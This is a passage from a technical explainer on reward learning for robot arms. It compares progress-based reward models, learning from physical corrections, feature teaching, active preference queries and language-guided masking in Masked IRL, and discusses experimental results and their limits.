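*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between attempts. As in TaRL, the model treats the elapsed share of a successful demonstration as progress. Nobody has to label how much progress the robot made in a failed attempt, because the model only learns that the failure is worse than a successful attempt at the same task. It also learns from videos that run backwards and from videos of the wrong task. The training data contains more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people.

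An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that it can be misleading to check whether a progress reward rises steadily during successful attempts, as many researchers do. They measured this rise as the reward's correlation with time, and also measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The ranking score ranges from −1, with every pair in the wrong order, to 1, with every pair in the right order.

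| Training | Correlation with time in successful attempts | Ranking score | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions look almost equally good on successful attempts, but the first hardly separates success from failure. If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and the best version's 0.64 means 82%. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test, but they can give two attempts the same score, and these ties lower their ranking scores.

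On a real arm, Robometer raised the success rate of a pretrained policy from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the highest score to an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward's training had included wrong instructions to prevent this kind of error, but this only partly worked.

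The researchers also used the models to detect failures in 100 attempts, 70 of which had failed. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74. F1 combines two kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how often a model mistakes a failure for a success. If F1 is calculated for the 30 successes, a model that accepted all of them and 14 of the 70 failures would score 0.81, with a false-success rate of 20%. A model that accepted no failures but rejected ten of the successes would score about the same, and would be much safer for a robot that learns from the reward.

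### RARM

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures that look like progress. Its method withholds the reward when confidence is low. It divides one successful demonstration into short reference clips, each with a progress value between 0 and 1. A network trained on ordinary videos compares the robot's latest movements with every clip and finds the best match.

Suppose the robot's highest progress so far is 0.5, and its latest movements match the reference clip at progress 0.6. If the match is strong enough, progress rises to 0.6 and the robot earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, progress stays at 0.5 and it earns nothing. RARM sets the required match strength in advance by comparing clips of the reference with each other. The robot also earns nothing for hovering or repeating a step.

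Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth. RARM gave the failed attempt half as much reward as the successful one, while four other models gave it between 82% and 97% as much. Without the confidence check, RARM gave the failed attempt 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. These figures come from a single pair of attempts, so they show how the check works but don't measure how often it prevents a false success.

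The robot experiments provide stronger evidence. Training on each of the four tasks started from a pretrained policy, and the table shows the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

| Task | No further training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
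| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

In the hand-over task, training with Robometer's detailed reward worked much worse than training with a simple signal for success. A reward model that had performed well on its developers' robot was harmful on another. Each of the three teams found its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

RARM's reward has a drawback too, because it favours doing the task in the demonstrated way even if another way is better. The robot earns 1 each time its progress rises, however large the rise, so following the reference through 20 clips can earn 20, while a shortcut straight to the last clip earns 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distinct solution strategies remain an open problem.

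They also tested recovery by pushing a simulated arm off course during an attempt. After a 20 cm displacement, RARM policies succeeded 48% of the time and Robometer policies 24%. Without the push, the rates were 96% and 49%. Both sets of policies lost about half of their successes, so RARM's were better overall but not proportionally better at recovering.

A confidence check helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. A loose grasp can look exactly like a firm one, and it will then match the reference strongly. Yang et al. and Liang et al. both name grasp stability and contact forces as weaknesses of camera-based rewards.

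Like other measures of progress, these models can also miss what the person wanted the robot to avoid along the way. The scoring rules for RoboReward's artificial failures use only the final state, so an arm that puts the mug on the coaster can get a perfect 5 even if it carried hot coffee over the laptop. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has not learned to predict safety-critical states, and suggest adding a separate output for them. To train that output, someone would have to label the moments when the robot did something dangerous, even in attempts that ended well.

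## Can language, corrections and taught features bring the reward closer to what was meant?

A person standing next to the arm can push it away as it carries the coffee towards the laptop, which marks the moment as dangerous without anyone labelling video. Unlike a demonstration, which shows what the person would do, a push shows what is wrong with the path that the robot's current reward produces. It therefore supplies evidence in situations where that reward fails, even if no demonstration covered them.

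### Pushing the arm

Robot controllers traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as information about the reward instead. Their robot responds in three steps:

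1. It bends its planned trajectory τR in the direction of the push, moving the neighbouring waypoints as well and keeping the endpoints in place. The result, τH, is its guess at the trajectory the person wants.
2. It adds up the features along both trajectories and changes the weights to w + α(F(τH) − F(τR)), where α is a small positive number.
3. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

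The second step resembles the correction step of maximum entropy IRL, with the robot's own plan in place of the model's average prediction. Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a similar assumption, that the person's intended trajectory has a probability proportional to exp(w · F(τH) − λ‖τH − τR‖²), where the last term represents the effort of pushing. Approximating the normalising sum around the current plan leaves a log-probability of w · (F(τH) − F(τR)), plus a term that doesn't depend on the weights. This has no maximum, because larger weights always fit better. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore subtract ‖w − w0‖² / 2α, which penalises moving far from the initial weights w0, and set the derivative to zero to get the update.

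By choosing α, the designer therefore decides how far one push can move the weights. The weights keep changing until the person lets go. If α is small, the final weight on distance to the laptop is roughly the smallest one that made the path acceptable, and the person might have preferred a larger one.

Ten people pushed a seven-joint JACO arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Learning from the pushes significantly reduced participants' effort and time spent pushing, and brought the arm's path closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 with impedance control to 5.1 with learning. Their rating of its predictability didn't change significantly, and one participant thought a hard push made it "fall into another mode". The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so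 it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature.

When the reward has several features, a correction can change weights the person didn't mean to change. Suppose someone pushes the cup down towards the table and accidentally twists the gripper. The height total falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the tilt total rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With α = 1, the weight on height falls by 0.3 as intended, but the weight on tilt rises by 0.1, so the robot also learns to tilt the coffee. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, avoid this by scaling all features to the same range and then updating only the weight of the feature that changed most.

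A study with 12 people compared the two rules on the real arm. When the robot started with wrong weights on both height and tilt, updating one weight at a time gave a final reward closer to the intended one. When only the weight on height was wrong, this rule kept the weight on tilt more accurate but left the weight on height less accurate. In both tasks it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught. However, the rules did not differ significantly in how much or how long people pushed, or in the overall regret of the arm's path during the task, most of which was complete before the robot learned the final reward.

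Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the weights from the whole sequence of pushes, which makes sense when one push only compensates for another.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A push can't change the weight on a feature the robot doesn't have. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, when the robot's known features don't explain a push well, it asks the person to teach the missing one. The person does this with a few feature traces (short guided movements), such as one that moves the arm away from the laptop.

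The person doesn't have to put a number on any position. The method, called FERL, assumes only that the feature value φ falls along each trace. For two states s and s′, it models the probability that s has the higher value as

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A small neural network learns φ from every pair of states in a trace, with the earlier state labelled as having the higher value. A trace of 40 states contains 780 such pairs, so ten traces provide 7,800. Another 90 pairs train the network to give all ten traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot then adds φ to its features with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push that its original features couldn't explain.

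A person familiar with the method used traces to teach six features on a real JACO arm. The researchers compared the learned features with known formulas at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or distance from the laptop. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

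Another experiment compared FERL with a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. In each of three tasks, the true reward put equal weight on one feature the robot knew and one it didn't. The IRL network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one for every amount of data tested, and it led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. The IRL reward didn't improve steadily with more demonstrations.

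One likely reason is that traces begin in places a good demonstrator avoids. Someone who protects the laptop never demonstrates carrying coffee above it, so the IRL network has to extrapolate the reward for that region, whereas every laptop trace begins there. By giving a trace, the teacher also tells the robot that this aspect of the scene should have its own feature.

The researchers still had to know which kind of input each feature needed. The available inputs were 27 position coordinates and the gripper's orientation. Training on both together worked badly because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave each network either positions or orientations.

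FERL also makes the reward easier to inspect than a single large network, although not as easy as a sum of written formulas. An engineer can read the weight on "laptop", but the teacher chose that name, and the feature itself is a network with two layers of 64 units. The engineer has to check separately that its values peak above the laptop and fall off in every direction. This is manageable because one feature should depend on only a few things, and its values can often be plotted on a map of the table.

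Twelve people who had not used FERL before also taught three features, by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from those taught by experts. Combined with expert pushes, these features still gave better rewards than IRL with expert demonstrations on the real arm. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. Teachers may therefore be able to tell when their teaching has worked, but the evidence is weak because there were so few participants, almost all of them men and all with technical backgrounds.

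*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends FERL to robots that start with no features. A person teaches each feature separately, then gives demonstrations from which the robot learns to combine them. This usually led to better rewards than learning everything from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

In the 12-person study, participants also knew what to teach because the researchers had described and shown each feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they might when they grab the arm because something looks wrong. Some wishes, such as "make me comfortable", may be too abstract to express by moving an arm from more of a feature to less of it.

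### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

If a cup stands next to the laptop, a trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other, and more traces of the same kind won't show which object the person means. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person change the scene instead. The robot replays the same movement while the person drags the laptop out of its way in extended reality. The arm's speed, posture and distance from the cup stay the same, so the edit can only be about the laptop.

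Their method, FERRET, learns features from both kinds of trace. One version describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop 20 cm to the left gives the network the same input as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right. When the laptop and cup were side by side, no model they tested could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop instead, this version learned a feature close to the true one. FERL couldn't link the feature to the laptop, and two versions based on graph neural networks marked too large an area as undesirable.

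Scene edits can also change an object's properties, such as by swapping a full cup for an empty one. Ngui and colleagues did not test such an edit, but they did use ordinary arm movements to teach FERRET that the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. They added traces with a closed cup, during which the feature was supposed to stay constant. The graph versions, which had done worse at separating the laptop from the cup, had almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people would think of moving the laptop.

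### Choosing what to ask

People don't always know which demonstration or correction would be most useful. A robot can find a useful question by keeping several candidate rewards and asking the person to choose between two trajectories that those rewards rank differently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward's weights, then refines the estimate with such questions. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot picks the best next question each time.

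The two-path example shows what "best" can mean. The demonstrations did not show whether the teacher likes long paths (weights of 0.69 on length and −0.69 on closeness to the laptop) or dislikes them (weights of −1 and −2.39). Suppose both are equally plausible. The robot can ask about the original paths A and B, about A and the equally close but longer path E, or about B and the long detour D.

The robot can choose a question by its information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the reward. An older criterion, volume removal, picks the question whose least informative answer rules out the most probability. The last row of the table shows the same path twice.

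| Question | Chance of the second answer if the teacher likes length | If the teacher dislikes length | Information gain | Probability removed by the least informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% | 80% | 0 bits | 20% |
| A or E | 67% | 27% | 0.12 bits | 47% |
| B or D | 80% | 12% | 0.37 bits | 46% |
| B or B | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

Information gain favours the question "B or D?", because the lengths of these two paths differ by 2 instead of 1, so the two teachers would answer more differently. Volume removal favours the useless question, in which both paths are the same. Each answer then has a probability of 50% under every reward, which the criterion counts as removing half the probability, although the robot learns nothing. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes this fault and notes that methods based on volume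 removal rely on finding a local optimum instead. Questions with high information gain are also easier to answer, because the robot learns little when the person can only guess.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes another criterion, maximum regret. The robot picks the two plausible rewards for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward, and shows the best path under each. If the four paths are the only options, this also leads to B or D.

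Learning all the weights precisely may waste the person's time. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) focuses the robot's questions on differences that affect behaviour, such as those that change how it ranks trajectories. They report better results than with information gain in several experiments, including one where a simulated assistive robot had to transfer what it learned to a new setting. But if the arm will only ever choose between A and B, a robot using this method has no reason to ask about length. It will behave correctly, but the sign of its weight on length won't show what the person prefers.

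Computing a good question takes time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) generates several at once. Combining questions with other kinds of feedback is harder while someone is holding the robot's arm. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, earlier methods needed either prior information about the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory.

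The robot can only ask about differences between the rewards it is considering, however well it chooses its questions. If none of those rewards depends on the cup's distance from the person's body, the robot will not choose questions to find out whether the cup should stay away from it.

### Saying what matters

People can name the important object in a few words. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines such instructions with demonstrations of a seven-joint Franka arm handing over a coffee mug. A single neural network learns the rewards for many preferences. It takes the instruction and a state of 19 numbers for the gripper's position (3) and rotation (9), the positions of the person and the laptop (3 each), and the height of the table (1).

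Earlier methods also gave the instruction to the reward network as an input, but the network had to learn what the words implied from the demonstrations. If the person stands beside the laptop in every demonstration, the network may learn to reward avoiding both, even when the instruction mentions only the laptop. Masked IRL first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. The model outputs a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "stay away from the laptop", a good mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

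Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask.

The first is the usual maximum entropy loss. The second is

L_mask = E[Σ_s Σ_j (1 − mⱼ) |R(s⁽ʲ⁾) − R(s)|],

where E is the average over the demonstrations and the sums run over the states s in a demonstration and the 19 numbers j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same as s except that the algorithm has added random noise to number j. If j matters, 1 − mⱼ is zero and the term disappears. If j doesn't matter, any change in the reward adds to the loss. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

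When the person always stands beside the laptop, a reward based on distance to the person and one based on distance to the laptop both fit the demonstrations, but the first now incurs a larger penalty. The penalty doesn't exclude every shortcut. If the laptop never moved during the demonstrations, the network could learn to avoid one fixed area of the table using only the gripper's position. The mask marks that position as relevant, so this shortcut would incur no penalty. Demonstrations with the laptop in different places are still necessary.

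Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a single mistake by the language model would then remove information the reward needs. With the penalty, the network can still use a wrongly masked number if that improves the fit enough. In the experiments, setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked with both.

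### How well does Masked IRL work?

For the simulated experiments, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences with five features: distance to the table, to the laptop, to the person and to the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. They trained the network on 40 of these, then briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others.

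The main test of Masked IRL was how often its learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher. It matched or beat the earlier approach of using the instruction only as an input, which needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. However, the feeding and reaching experiments showed that a reward can rank recorded trajectories well and still train a bad policy.

Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations on the real arm by guiding it by hand, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues tested the rewards on preferences absent from training and measured both regret and accuracy. Masked IRL reduced regret by 44.8% with the language model's masks and by 59.4% with perfect ones, compared with using the instruction only as an input. The language model's mistakes therefore made regret about 36% higher than it was with perfect masks.

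This is a milder test of regret than training a policy, because the robot only used the learned reward to choose among recorded test trajectories and could not find new movements that exploited errors in the reward. The results show that the masks help a robot choose among sensible movements, but not what a policy trained on the reward would do.

### Clarifying vague instructions

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" or "table". Masked IRL gives another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration stays much farther from the table than the shortest path does, the model can infer "stay away from the table". The instruction and the movement each help clarify the other. If several interpretations fit, the model can return more than one, and training uses them all.

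Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences for staying close to, or away from, the table, the laptop or the person. The clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how clarifying affected the masks.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that really matter | Numbers that matter and are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
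| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarifying removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but it didn't reduce the share of relevant numbers left out. Leaving out a relevant number is the more serious mistake, because training then makes the reward less sensitive to something the person cares about.

Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory more often than any of the alternatives on new preferences. But to train on these instructions, Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and used the most accurate run. They could identify it because they knew the correct instructions. A user's robot would have to rely on a single run or ask the user to check the result.

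### Reading the mask

The mask is easy to read, and an engineer who sees that it leaves out the person's position can object before training begins. But the mask only describes what the reward should ignore, so the engineer can't tell from it how the reward uses the rest. If the mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop, the network could reward staying away from the laptop, staying near it, or staying 12 cm to its left.

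The mask also does not guarantee that the network ignores the masked numbers, because the penalty only discourages the network from using them. Unlike many explanations, however, the mask can be tested by anyone with access to the network. When Hwang and colleagues added noise to the supposedly irrelevant numbers in the real-robot data, the reward varied less with Masked IRL than with the other methods. An engineer could run the same test on a particular robot to find out which masked numbers still affect its reward.

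The preferences in these experiments were also simpler than many real ones. Every feature that mattered had a weight of the same size, so a network that had learned which features mattered and in which direction had no unequal trade-offs left to learn. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop and the person" doesn't specify how to trade one distance against the other, and neither does a mask that marks both.

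### Whose preference is it?

The two experts in the real-robot experiment demonstrated preferences they had been given, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with a known weight vector. The experiment doesn't test whether Masked IRL can recover preferences that people haven't stated. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" may also want the mug to stay upright but think that too obvious to mention. The language model would probably mark the mug's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty would then discourage the reward from depending on it, even if every demonstration kept the mug level.

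Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objectives in their study themselves because they had no direct access to what each participant wanted. They showed people the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the first to match the second. This measures how well a push communicates a known goal, but not what happens when people are unsure what they want or change their minds after seeing the robot move.

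Bıyık and Sadigh used their batches of questions in a study to learn human users' preferences. Personal preferences have no formula to compare the result with, but people can still judge it. Researchers could let each participant teach the arm freely, then show them three paths in random order: the one it learned from them, the one it learned from someone else and the one it would have taken without teaching. If participants didn't prefer the path learned from their own teaching, the robot would have learned something other than what they meant, however well its reward fitted their pushes and instructions.
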